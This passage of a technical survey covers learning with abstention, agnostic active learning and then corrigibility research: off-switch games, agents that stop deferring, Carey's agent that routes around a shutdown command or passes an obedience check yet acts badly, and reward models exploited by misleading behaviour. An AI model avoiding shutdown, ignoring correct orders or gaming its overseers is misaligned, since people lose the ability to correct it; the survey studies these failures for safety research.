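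The standard based on D does not help with yes/no concepts. If the nearest hypothesis is wrong about even one input, as in the bar example, then D is 1 and every possible answer meets the requirement. The standard suits quantities such as costs and probabilities, for which the nearest hypothesis can be slightly wrong on every input. The modified enumeration algorithm also replaces one assumption with another, that D is set high enough. A learner that sets D too low may eliminate the nearest hypothesis and lose the guarantee.

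### Trading mistakes for fewer questions

Even when realizability holds, a learner that is allowed no mistakes can be forced to answer ⊥ ("don't know") very often. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, give an example that amounts to a lock with a single *n*-bit code. A learner that is allowed one mistake can predict "won't open" every time until it is wrong, and then it has the code. A KWIK learner, which is allowed none, may have to answer ⊥ as many as 2ⁿ − 1 times, because any code it hasn't yet seen tried might be the right one.

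With some infinite classes, a learner that requires unanimity hardly ever answers. Balsubramani describes points spread along two separate arcs, with the positive cases on one and the negative cases on the other. Many straight lines separate the arcs. After any finite number of labels, the lines consistent with those labels still disagree about almost every new point, so the learner abstains with probability 1. *reliable prediction*, a page from an alignment wiki, notes that KWIK guarantees are hard to prove for anything more complicated than a small finite set of hypotheses or a class of linear predictors.

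Sayedi and colleagues let the learner make up to *k* mistakes. For *k* = 1, it looks at how the candidates split on each input. If fewer than √|H| of them are in the minority, it gives the majority's answer, and otherwise it says ⊥. Each ⊥ removes at least √|H| candidates, so there can be at most √|H| of them before the first mistake. A mistake leaves only the minority, which has fewer than √|H| members, and the learner finishes with the enumeration algorithm. The total is at most 2√|H|. With 10,000 hypotheses, one permitted mistake reduces the maximum number of ⊥s from 9,999 to 200. In general the bound is

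(k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k+1)),

which is about 65 for two mistakes.

This result still assumes realizability, and without it the learner can make more mistakes than allowed. Unlike in KWIK, the learner sees the true label in every round, even after it has given an answer. In the bar example, it would predict "no fight" for {A, B}, see the fight, and find its version space empty. It detects the problem because of the extra labels, and an ordinary enumeration learner with the same labels would detect it too.

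Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, worked out the best possible tradeoff between mistakes and ⊥s for any given class. They then dropped realizability and assumed that the truth differs from some hypothesis on at most *l* inputs. They proved that for some finite classes, any learner that outputs ⊥ only finitely many times must make at least *l* mistakes in the worst case. This is true of a class with a single hypothesis if the *l* exceptions can be anywhere among infinitely many inputs, because the learner cannot tell when one is coming. The assumption is equivalent to realizability for a larger class, which contains every hypothesis in *H* with up to *l* of its answers reversed.

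Other work compares the learner with the best member of its class. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) assigns losses to mistakes and abstentions and bounds the learner's regret, the amount by which its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. KWIK is close to the special case in which a mistake carries infinite loss. In *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021) show that the option to abstain can restore the large savings in labels that learners get under realizability, even when the loss for abstaining is just below the average loss of a random guess.

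Unanimity also has an agnostic version. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015) assume that inputs are random draws from a fixed source, so that errors in training are a fair guide to later errors. Their learner keeps every hypothesis whose training error is close to the lowest, even if it has made mistakes, and answers only when all of these agree. With high probability, the best hypothesis in the class is among them, and then every answer the learner gives matches that hypothesis's answer. The margin above the lowest training error has to be wide. In the version Balsubramani describes, the margin for 95 percent reliability is 54 percentage points with 10,000 labels and a class flexible enough to label some set of ten inputs in every possible way, but no set of eleven. With a million labels, it is still 6.6 points.

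In the bar, this approach works much better than strict elimination. If all seven groups are equally common and the learner has enough labels, it keeps only the two best hypotheses, in which C is the peacemaker and either A or B is the instigator. They disagree about {A} and {B}, so the learner abstains on those groups. It is right about {C}, {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}. For {A, B, C} it predicts peace, although there was a fight every time all three were there in its training data. It uses those labels only to rank its hypotheses, and all six are wrong about that group, so the labels do not change the ranking.

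## Choosing questions from disagreement when every candidate is wrong

A KWIK learner has to respond to whatever input comes next, whereas an active learner chooses which inputs from a large unlabelled supply a person should label. This helps when inputs such as photographs are plentiful but the person has little time to label them. Many active learners choose inputs on which their candidate hypotheses disagree. If every candidate is wrong, the learner can ask about the wrong inputs, and the answers can eliminate the best hypothesis available.

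### Asking only where the candidates disagree

Cohn, Atlas and Ladner published the basic algorithm in 1994. It uses the disagreement region of the candidates V, which is the set of inputs on which at least two of them give different answers:

DIS(V) = { x : h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x) for some h₁, h₂ in V }.

The learner goes through the unlabelled inputs one at a time. Like the enumeration algorithm, it asks only about inputs inside this region and removes every candidate that contradicts the answer. *Rates of Convergence in Active Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) describes this as the least one could expect of an active learner. The learner never requests a label it could have worked out, but it does not look for especially informative inputs.

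In the version of the tank task where the learner must tell tanks from empty forest, suppose the photographs' brightness is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and every hypothesis has the form "tank if the brightness is at least z". If one of these hypotheses is exactly right, the disagreement region is the gap between the brightest photograph labelled "no tank" and the dimmest one labelled "tank". Each label from inside the gap shrinks it by between a quarter and a half on average, so the number of labels needed to reach an error rate of ε grows like log(1/ε), compared with 1/ε for randomly chosen photographs. For an error rate of one in a thousand, a learner that always asked about the middle of the gap would need about ten labels instead of roughly a thousand.

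### How one label deletes the best rule

Now suppose no brightness rule is exactly right. Tanks appear in 95 percent of the pictures brighter than 0.5 and in 5 percent of the dimmer ones. The best rule puts the threshold at 0.5 and is wrong on 5 percent of pictures.

The learner asks about a picture with a brightness of 0.9, which happens to show an empty field in sunshine, and the person correctly answers "no tank". That answer contradicts every rule with a threshold of 0.9 or below, including the best one, so the learner deletes them all. The remaining rules agree that anything dimmer than 0.9 is "no tank", so the learner never asks about those pictures again. Even the best remaining rule is wrong on about 41 percent of pictures.

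The learner will usually delete the best rule eventually, because each label has a 5 percent chance of contradicting it. After 14 labels, the learner has more likely than not deleted it. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006) note in *Agnostic Active Learning* that a small amount of badly placed noise can also ruin binary search for a threshold. A learner that collects labels for 1,000 random pictures and picks the rule with the fewest mistakes avoids this problem, because one picture of a sunny field hardly changes the count.

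### Deleting only rules that are statistically worse

Balcan and colleagues proposed a repair called A², for "agnostic active". It works in rounds:

1. The learner draws inputs at random, skips those outside the disagreement region, and asks the person to label the rest.
2. From these labels it calculates a lower and an upper bound on each candidate's error rate within the region. The bounds have to hold for all candidates at once with high probability.
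3. It deletes a candidate only if that candidate's lower bound is higher than some other candidate's upper bound.
4. Once the disagreement region has shrunk by half, the learner starts a new round with fresh labels from the smaller region.
5. It stops when its bounds show that its chosen hypothesis is within ε of the best one in the class.

In the brightness example, suppose the first round measures every error rate to within 8 percentage points. The threshold at 0.5 has an error rate of 5 percent, so its upper bound is 13 percent. The learner deletes the threshold at 0.9 because its error rate is 41 percent, and the lower bound of 33 percent is above 13 percent. It keeps the threshold at 0.6, which has an error rate of 14 percent and a lower bound of 6 percent. The remaining thresholds lie between about 0.32 and 0.68.

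From then on, the learner asks only about pictures in that range. This doesn't bias the comparison, because two candidates can differ in error rate only on pictures where they disagree, and all of those are in the range. It also makes the difference in error rate easier to see. The error rates of the thresholds at 0.5 and 0.6 differ by 9 percentage points over all pictures, but by about 25 within the range.

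A² assumes only that input-label pairs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The best hypothesis can be wrong for any reason, including those Balcan and colleagues list: a mismatch between the class and the target, random labels, or malicious labels. The theory treats all of these as "noise". Even a correct label for a sunny empty field counts as noise, because the best brightness rule gets it wrong.

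A later algorithm by Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni finds, for each new input, the best hypothesis that answers "tank" and the best that answers "no tank". If one has made clearly more mistakes so far, the algorithm fills in the other's answer without asking for the true label, and every later hypothesis has to agree with that answer. Hanneke points out that this answer is a "denoised" version of the true label, meaning the label that the best hypothesis in the class would give. If that hypothesis is wrong about sunny empty fields, the algorithm can record "tank" for them and treat that label as settled.

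### The disagreement coefficient

How much a learner saves depends on how quickly the disagreement region shrinks as the candidates get closer to the best hypothesis. The disagreement coefficient measures this. Let B(h, r) be the set of hypotheses that differ from h on at most a share r of inputs. The coefficient of h is

θ = sup over r > 0 of P(DIS(B(h, r))) / r,

where P gives the share of inputs in a region. If θ is small, hypotheses that are nearly the same as h disagree only in a small region.

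For brightness thresholds, θ is 2. Rules that differ from a given threshold on at most 3 percent of pictures have thresholds within 0.03 of it, so together they disagree on 6 percent of pictures. For flat boundaries through the centre of a sphere in *d* dimensions, with inputs spread evenly over its surface, Hanneke puts θ between about 0.8√d and 3.1√d. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) derives an upper bound on θ for decision trees.

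The coefficient can be large for rare categories. If a rule labels pictures "yes" only when their brightness is between two limits, and 1 percent of pictures fall in that range, θ is 100. A rule with a similarly narrow range elsewhere gives nearly all the same answers, because both rules label almost every picture "no". A learner may therefore agree with the right rule on 98 percent of pictures without having located the rare cases.

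When some hypothesis is exactly right, the Cohn–Atlas–Ladner algorithm halves the disagreement region roughly every θ·d labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here *d* is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

### What an imperfect class costs

In the agnostic setting, the learner is guaranteed, with high probability, an error rate of at most ν + ε, where ν is the lowest error rate in the class. If ν is 5 percent and ε is 1 percent, the learner's error rate should be at most 6 percent.

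The number of labels grows with ν²/ε². Once the learner has deleted the clearly bad candidates, the rest differ from the best one on a share of roughly ν of the inputs, so the disagreement region covers a share of about θν. A difference of ε in overall error rate is a difference of ε/(θν) within that region. Detecting it takes about (θν/ε)² labels, just as detecting a small bias in a coin takes a number of flips proportional to one over the bias squared.

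With ν = 5 percent and ε = 1 percent, ν²/ε² is 25. Hanneke's bounds multiply this by θ²d for A² and by θd for the algorithm of Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni. For brightness thresholds, where θ = 2 and d = 1, that gives 100 and 50. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they show how the number of labels grows, not how many a real learner would need. With the same factors left out, random sampling needs about ν/ε², or 500. If ε falls to 0.1 percent, ν²/ε² rises to 2,500. If ν is zero, this term disappears and the number of labels grows only with log(1/ε).

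No active learner can avoid this in general. Balcan and colleagues cite a lower bound of order ν²/ε² on the number of questions any active learning algorithm needs. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) describes an algorithm whose expected number of questions includes a term proportional to ν times the number of inputs seen, and in the worst case such a term is unavoidable. With an imperfect class, the learner may therefore have to keep asking about a fixed share of the inputs it sees.

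Hanneke proves faster rates for the favourable case where all the hypotheses with nearly the lowest error rate also give nearly the same answers. Misspecification can break that condition. For example, if the two best hypotheses are a brightness rule and a contrast rule, and each is wrong on a different 5 percent of pictures, they disagree on 10 percent of pictures.

Disagreement is also a crude guide to which questions are useful. *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* (2021) shows that, on some problems, any learner that picks questions uniformly at random from the disagreement region performs poorly. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) describes an algorithm that can skip many questions in that region if their answers would reveal little about the best hypothesis.

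For almost two decades, general bounds for agnostic active learning had a factor such as θ in their leading term. When θ reaches 1/ν, which is 20 in this example, a bound of θν²/ε² labels is no better than the bound for random sampling. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removes the factor from the leading term with a new algorithm and shows that the resulting bound is optimal. For any hypothesis class, the leading term is now smaller than that for random sampling by a factor proportional to ν, which here means 25 compared with 500. This settled an open question about how many labels it takes to get close to ν, but it does not reduce ν.

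### Where the remaining errors are

In the brightness example, the 5 percent of pictures that the best rule in the class gets wrong are all the sunny empty fields and all the tanks in dim light. If the system is meant to find tanks under cloud, this rule misses every one of them, yet a learner that returns it has still met its guarantee. The guarantee also covers only inputs from the original distribution. If sunny empty fields and dimly lit tanks later make up half of the pictures, the same rule will be wrong half the time.

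The learner may not know how large ν is. Balcan and colleagues find that for some classes, A² can choose a hypothesis within ε of the best with fewer labels than it would need to estimate that hypothesis's error rate to within ε. It can establish that no other candidate is much better without establishing whether the best is wrong on 5 or 30 percent of inputs. The learner could estimate that error rate from a separate random sample. If the true rate were 5 percent, an estimate from 400 labels would typically be within about 2 percentage points of it.

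*Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) replaces the overall average error rate with the highest error rate among several groups of inputs. Suppose one group contains sunny tanks and another contains sunny empty fields, with the same range of brightness in each. Any brightness threshold then has error rates on the two groups that add up to 100 percent, so the higher one is at least 50 percent. The developers could tell from that figure, but not from the 5 percent average, that the class is inadequate. But someone has to define the groups beforehand, and anyone who knows to separate sunny fields from sunny tanks has already noticed the ambiguity.

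### Refining a brightness threshold

In Arbital's version of the tank task, the learner asks about fields of random pixels, just as the Cohn–Atlas–Ladner algorithm would if it could make up its own inputs. The candidates are brightness thresholds that disagree about intermediate brightness, and every "not tanks" answer rules out some of them. The answers never rule out all the candidates, because a threshold just below the dimmest tank photograph fits every answer. With θ equal to 2, this is one of the easiest problems for an active learner, and ten questions can locate the threshold to within a thousandth of the scale.

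Real photographs would make better questions. Balcan and colleagues note that people have difficulty labelling artificial inputs, and their learner can request labels only for inputs it has observed. A real photograph of intermediate brightness might show a tank under a cloudy sky, and its label would then be evidence against the brightness hypothesis.

But the supply of photographs has to contain such a case. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, studies when a supply of observed inputs is as good as the freedom to ask about any input. The intended concept is a flat boundary that divides the inputs in two, and the learner's class contains it. Under two conditions on how the inputs are spread out, the learner needs about as few labels with the supply as with free choice. But in three or more dimensions, however many unlabelled inputs the supply holds,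 some such distribution makes the informative ones so rare that the learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels. Since this can happen even when the class contains the right boundary, a learner with only brightness rules cannot count on finding the photographs that would show its rules are wrong.

Arbital suggests two ways to look for a second concept. The learner could block the concept it has already found and try to learn a different one from the same examples. It could also generate random inputs that satisfy its concept and check whether they can be told apart from the real positive examples. A bright field of random pixels satisfies the brightness rule but looks nothing like a photograph of a tank, so the rule must have left something out. Both methods are only sketches, and they need a learner that can represent more than brightness.

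In a comment on the page, one reader objects that a fairly sophisticated system could predict what a person would say about two proposed classifications, so the difficulty is getting the system to care about the answer. The reply is that a system still using induction to learn what a "user" is, or what a user wants, cannot assume it has already learned this. Earlier, easier conclusions can help with later ones, but only if the designers know how far to trust them.

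### When informative questions give unrepresentative data

A² keeps the comparison between candidates fair by comparing them only on the region where they disagree. Many other active learners use a model to estimate which question would be most informative, then fit that model to the answers. If the model is wrong, the learner can both choose misleading data and draw wrong conclusions from them.

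Tang and colleagues test this with a learner that fits a straight line to data whose true average is 1 + 2x − 0.5x², for inputs spread evenly from −4 to 4. For a straight line, the most informative inputs are always the two ends of the range. The best line for the whole range is about −1.7 + 2x, with a mean squared error of 5.7. If the learner asks only about −4 and 4, equally often, it approaches the line −7 + 2x, which is correct at both ends but has a mean squared error of 34.

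Tang and colleagues' three-part formula for the error shows what the choice of questions can change. Let f* be the truth, f̄ the best predictor in the class and f̂ the predictor the learner has found, with averages over the inputs on which people will use it. Then

E[(f̂ − f*)²] = E[(f̄ − f*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2E[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)].

The questions cannot affect the first term. In the example, they raise the second term from zero to 28.4. The third term is positive when the learner's own error tends to be in the same direction as the class's error, and negative when the two partly cancel.

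Their method, R-IDeA, gives each possible question a score that is the product of three factors:

- the expected information gain, which is the only factor in standard Bayesian experimental design;
- a factor that is larger if the question would make the data more like the inputs the system will face in use;
- a factor that is larger where the current predictor is far from a second predictor, which stands in for the unknown f̄.

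The third factor is meant to find inputs where f̄ lies between the truth and the current predictor, so that moving the predictor towards f̄ also moves it towards the truth. But the factor measures only the distance between f̄ and the current predictor. If the truth is 0, f̄ is 1 and the current predictor is −9, that distance is large even though f̄ does not lie between the other two.

In the straight-line experiment, each method asked 10 questions in each of 20 runs. Tang and colleagues divided each method's final error by the error from random questions. With a correctly specified model, the ratio was 1, so the choice of method made no difference. With the straight line, R-IDeA's ratio was below 1, while the standard method's was above 1, so its questions led to more error than random ones. Both results held after a cubic term made the misspecification more severe, although R-IDeA's advantage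 shrank. The third term of the formula cannot explain that advantage because it is zero for every straight line the learner might fit. This is because the errors of the best line are uncorrelated with any straight line over the test inputs.

R-IDeA also did best in two other main experiments. In one, the learner took 30 measurements to locate two sound sources, using a model with the wrong source strength and background level. In the other, it chose when to take 10 blood samples over 24 hours, using the wrong model of how the body absorbs a drug. However, the results depend on how much weight R-IDeA gives to representative data. With a weight of 1, it beat random questions in the drug experiment but lost to them in the sound experiment. With a weight of 0.25, it lost to them in the drug experiment. Tang and colleagues have no automatic way to choose the weight, so a developer who does not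 know how the model is wrong cannot be sure of doing better than random sampling.

### Abstaining when the candidates are nearly right

An active learner can also waste questions on inputs whose labels are close to a coin flip, because its candidates' predictions remain uncertain there no matter how many labels it gets. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (Zhu and Nowak, 2022) lets the learner abstain on such inputs. Each abstention counts as slightly less than the expected error of a random guess, for example 0.49 of a mistake instead of 0.5.

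Each candidate in the method gives the probability of a positive label. The learner abstains on an input if all the candidates' probabilities are very close to one half, and answers if they are all on the same side of one half. It requests a label only in the remaining cases. When the class contains the true probabilities, the number of labels grows only as a power of log(1/ε) as ε shrinks. It also grows with the inverse square of the discount for abstaining, which is a factor of 10,000 when the discount is 0.01.

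Zhu and Nowak then relax realizability. They assume that some candidate is within κ of the true probability on every input, and their learner keeps a larger set of candidates so that it doesn't delete this one. The learner doesn't need to know κ, but the guarantee holds only if κ is no larger than ε. For a target ε of 1 percent, some candidate has to be within one percentage point of the true probability on every input.

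A learner with only brightness rules cannot meet that condition. Two pictures can be equally bright even if one shows a tank and the other an empty field. The correct probabilities of a tank are 1 and 0, but any brightness rule gives both pictures the same probability, so it is off by at least 0.5 on one of them.

However, the assumption can hold exactly if the learner's only input is brightness. When brightness is above 0.5, the true probability of a tank is 95 percent, and the class may well contain a rule that gives this figure. The learner then answers "tank" for every sunny picture and is wrong about every sunny empty field. It would abstain only if tanks appeared in about half of the sunny pictures.

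## Why an agent with the wrong candidates may stop accepting correction

The learners discussed so far only label inputs. An agent that acts, such as a household robot or a software assistant, also has to learn what a person wants, and the person may need to stop it if it has learned the wrong thing. One proposal is to keep the agent unsure of the person's goals, so that it has a reason to let the person stop it. The agent loses that reason if all its candidate goals wrongly favour the same action.

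### What an agent gains by deferring

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the basic argument. An agent is considering an action whose value to a person is U. The person knows U, but the agent has only a probability distribution over it. The agent tries to get the best result for the person. It can act at once, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the agent off.

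A rational person allows the action only if U is at least 0, so deferring yields max(U, 0). If the agent decides alone, it can do no better than the larger of E[U] and 0. The gain from deferring is therefore

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks that the action might help and might also do harm.

Suppose U is either +2 or −3. The table shows how the gain shrinks as the agent becomes more confident of +2.

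| Weight on +2 | Expected value of acting alone | Expected value of deferring | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 99% | 1.95 | 1.98 | 0.03 |
| 100% | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If asking a question lowers the payoff by 0.05, the agent acts without asking once its weight on +2 passes about 98.3 percent. If the true value is −3, the person then loses 3, which a single question would have prevented. The formula uses the agent's beliefs, and a learner whose candidates are all wrong can still become nearly certain of one of them, as in the coin examples.

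Asking usually has a drawback. Freedman and Gleave point out in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022) that a household robot would be practically useless if it asked permission before picking up each mug. An agent that takes this drawback into account will sometimes act without asking.

The person may also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. An agent that is certain of U will defer only if it believes the person never errs. If it is certain that U is +2 and sees a 1 percent chance that the person will wrongly refuse, deferring lowers U by 0.02 on average and brings no benefit. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that, when the person is not fully rational, an agent must be uncertain to leave its off switch alone.

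However, uncertainty may not be enough to make an agent defer. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, imagines an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. It treats the value to Alice as equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and deferring is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer is always right. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 percent.

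At 2 percent, the assistant would be willing to hear Alice's answer but would want to book even if she said "no". It would then think she was about 84 percent likely to dislike the hotel, but the average loss in that case is only 5, against an average gain of 45 if the "no" was a mistake. Neth objects that this makes safety depend on the agent's prior again, when the off-switch game was meant to avoid having to specify a person's goals correctly in advance.

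An agent may act without asking even when its model is correct. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that wants to run code to delete files. Only the person knows which operating system the computer has, and only the agent knows which system the code was written for. Always asking yields an average payoff of 1, while the best joint plan yields 1.75. In that plan, the agent runs old code without asking, because old code does little harm on the wrong system, and asks only about new code, which could crash the computer. But an agent that wrongly thinks the new code is harmless would run that without asking too.

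### Robots with missing or superfluous features

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that learns a person's goals from orders. In each round, the person orders one of several actions and the robot decides whether to obey. The value of an action a is θ·φ(a), a weighted sum of its features φ(a). The person knows the weights θ but sometimes orders a worse action, with

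P(order a) ∝ exp(θ·φ(a)/β),

where a larger β means a more error-prone person. The robot estimates θ from the orders so far and takes the action that its estimate ranks highest.

If the robot's model is right and it averages over all the weights that remain plausible, it does at least as well as a robot that always obeys. It does better if the person makes mistakes, because it can recognize some of them and disobey.

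When a robot's hypotheses leave out a relevant feature, a correct order can look like a mistake to it. Suppose a robot carrying coffee can take a route of 5, 7 or 9 metres, and the only feature it knows is length. The person orders the 7-metre route because the shortest one passes over a laptop. The robot takes the 5-metre route if it thinks the person prefers short routes, and the 9-metre route if it thinks they prefer long ones. No preference about length makes 7 metres the best choice, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and disobeys.

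In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than robots with the right model, and eventually did just as well. They could still learn the true goal by giving the extra features a weight of zero. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features.

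A wrong β matters less. If the robot has no prior and uses the weights that make the orders most likely, a wrong β multiplies all the weights by the same factor and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. If the robot has a prior, a wrong β can change the ranking.

Milli and colleagues also propose a check for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and, for each one, finds the weights that best explain that order alone. If the robot has the right features, the ordered action will nearly always be the best one under those weights. If it often isn't, the robot keeps obeying from then on. In the simulations, this check improved the results of robots with missing features and did not harm the results of other robots.

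### An error that no order can correct

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that an agent can be uncertain about the right quantity and still ignore the person. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, an agent works towards goals that only the person knows. In Carey's example, the agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The unknown θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10 percent of cases, a programming error flips a sign, and the agent calculates 2 + 52θ instead.

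The faulty agent has the correct prior over θ, but it thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, both of which are more than 1. It is still uncertain about θ, and orders can teach it more, but every value of θ leads it to the same wrong choice.

In 5 percent of cases, the sign is wrong and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. These losses lower the average result by 2.5, while the most the person can gain is 2, so the average is negative whatever orders the person gives. Adding a shutdown command does not help if the agent can decide whether to follow it.

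Carey then hard-codes the agent to obey the shutdown command. The person can now order the safe action and shut the agent down if it takes the risky path, which yields 0.9 on average. But if there is a path around the point where the command works, the faulty agent takes it and the average is negative again. Designers could give the agent a large reward for shutting down, but then it would also shut down when working properly. They could set the reward equal to what the agent expects from continuing, but then any small benefit from avoiding the command would make the agent avoid it.

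According to Carey, a wrong prior could cause the same failure with a trivial change to the example. Carey also shows how an agent could pass Milli and colleagues' check. Suppose the agent cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one, so it records both as the same action. It predicts the person's orders perfectly, but always performs the bad action once it starts acting on its own. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. The agent must also have no incentive to remove the module, and Carey leaves open how to achieve that.

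### A wrong model of the person's options

An agent can also misunderstand a person's choice because it is wrong about which options the person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

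Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four simulated grids containing a goal and patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best of the paths available to them. The robot inferred the person's goals from that path and its own list of the paths the person could have chosen. The table shows the average regret, which is the reward lost compared with a robot that had the right list. In the table, "best path" means the best of all the paths on either list.

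| Was the best path available to the person? | The robot's list of the person's options | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves some out | 0.04 |
| Yes | Includes extra ones | −0.04 |
| Yes | Leaves some out and includes extra ones | −0.001 |
| No | Includes extra ones | 0.23 |
| No | Leaves some out and includes extra ones | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did not change what the robot did. Swapping the person's list with the robot's reverses the sign of the regret, so the first two rows mirror each other. Freedman and colleagues prove that these errors cancel on average if the person would choose the same path from either list and each pair of lists is as likely as its reverse. A particular robot can still do badly because it has only one of the two lists. Robots that left options out also tended to be overconfident.

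The errors in the last row can be severe, with a worst-case regret of 24.7. Suppose the person can choose only between two bad paths and takes the one with slightly less lava. If every other path on the robot's list is shorter and has less lava, the robot concludes that the person likes lava and long walks, when in fact the person dislikes both. If the robot had to decide whether to defer, it would use these false beliefs to calculate the gain from deferring.

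Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list, which makes this reversal less likely. But in another experiment, a long list misled the robot. The person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot's list also included one that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. When the person walked through lava, the robot inferred that they preferred this to the path that avoided it, and the regret was 0.67.

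### Wrong reward models in recent work

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They fit a reward model to people's judgments and then train the language model to score well on it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a misspecified reward as

r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is the true probability that people would accept an answer and s is a feature that the preference data happened to reward.

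Suppose α is 0.5 and the language model gives two answers equally often. People would accept the first answer, which has s = 0, 90 percent of the time and the second, which has s = 1, 60 percent of the time. The rewards are 0.45 and 0.8, so training makes the second answer more frequent and the acceptance rate falls from 75 percent towards 60. The 2026 work gives another example in which training lowers true acceptance even though the reward had seemed predictive.

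A common safeguard penalizes the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves performance bounds for learning with this penalty, and the bounds include a separate term for misspecification. It also notes evidence that the penalty alone can fail, particularly when the reward model occasionally makes extremely large errors.

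In robotics, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that finds which features its training left unclear and asks about them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses similar information to choose which comparisons to show a person, but assumes the robot already has a set of candidate features. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) acknowledges that, in continuous environments, a learned reward is only as good as the features chosen for it. Even *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025), which drops the assumption that the learner can reproduce an expert's behaviour, still assumes the true reward is in its reward class.

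### Whether a broader prior restores deference

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records an exchange on this question between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper. In the example they discuss, an AI is sure that people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only about the colour. It has a reason to learn which colour they prefer, but once it knows, it has no reason to let them switch it off.

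Russell replies that this could happen only if the prior gave zero probability to every other goal, and that an agent with a weak prior would be cautious, ask permission and keep observing. Yudkowsky answers that an agent stops asking when it no longer expects further evidence to be worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. The average of its remaining candidate goals may still be far from what people want.

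Milli and colleagues' results support Russell, because extra features made the robot more obedient and did not stop it from learning the true goal. A broader prior would also help in Carey's example. If the faulty agent allowed for a sign error and believed, in line with Carey's assumptions, that people order the worse action at most 0.5 percent of the time, a prior weight of about 0.6 percent on the correct sign would be enough to make it obey an order to take the safe action. A prior over all computable reward functions would include the correct sign automatically, but Carey argues that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable.

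Russell also argues that a nearly correct goal would be good enough. If the prior excludes the true goal but includes one that differs from it by 0.1 percent, people would still get at least 99.9 percent of the value. This holds if the difference is in the results of pursuing each goal. A goal that fits past choices almost perfectly may do much worse in new situations, as the straight line fitted between 0 and 1 did at x = 4.

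A broad prior over goals does not solve the other problems. An agent also needs a good model of how a person's choices and answers depend on their goals. The robots in Freedman and colleagues' experiments started with a uniform prior that included the true goal, and some still inferred the opposite goal. Neth's assistant gave a 10 percent probability to Alice disliking the hotel, yet it would not defer.

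Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, try to broaden that model too. They describe an experiment in which evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learner with accurate information about what the evaluators believed could attribute their praise to grasping, and would not learn to hold its hand in front of the ball.

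Lang and Forré show that the learner does not need an exact model of these beliefs. It can use a broader model that "covers" the true one, meaning that it can represent every combination of goals and feedback the true model allows. The feedback must also be rich enough that only one way of valuing the possible behaviours fits it under the broader model. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal features of large AI models, but their work is theoretical and does not test this. Covering is still a form of realizability, because the broader model must be able to represent the right combination of goals and feedback.

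## Detecting that no candidate fits what the person wants

A learner cannot be sure that its hypothesis class is broad enough, so it also needs a way to detect when the right hypothesis is missing. Comparing the candidates shows only which is best, and even the best one may be wrong. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, give the example of a food inspector who believes that 1 percent of dishes are infected in a careful kitchen and 20 percent in a careless one. She tests five dishes and all are positive, which multiplies the odds that the kitchen is careless by about three million. But a careless kitchen would produce five positives on only about one visit in 3,000, so she begins to suspect that her test strips are contaminated.

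### When no candidate is left

The clearest sign that the class lacks the intended concept is an empty version space, which is proof if all the labels are correct.

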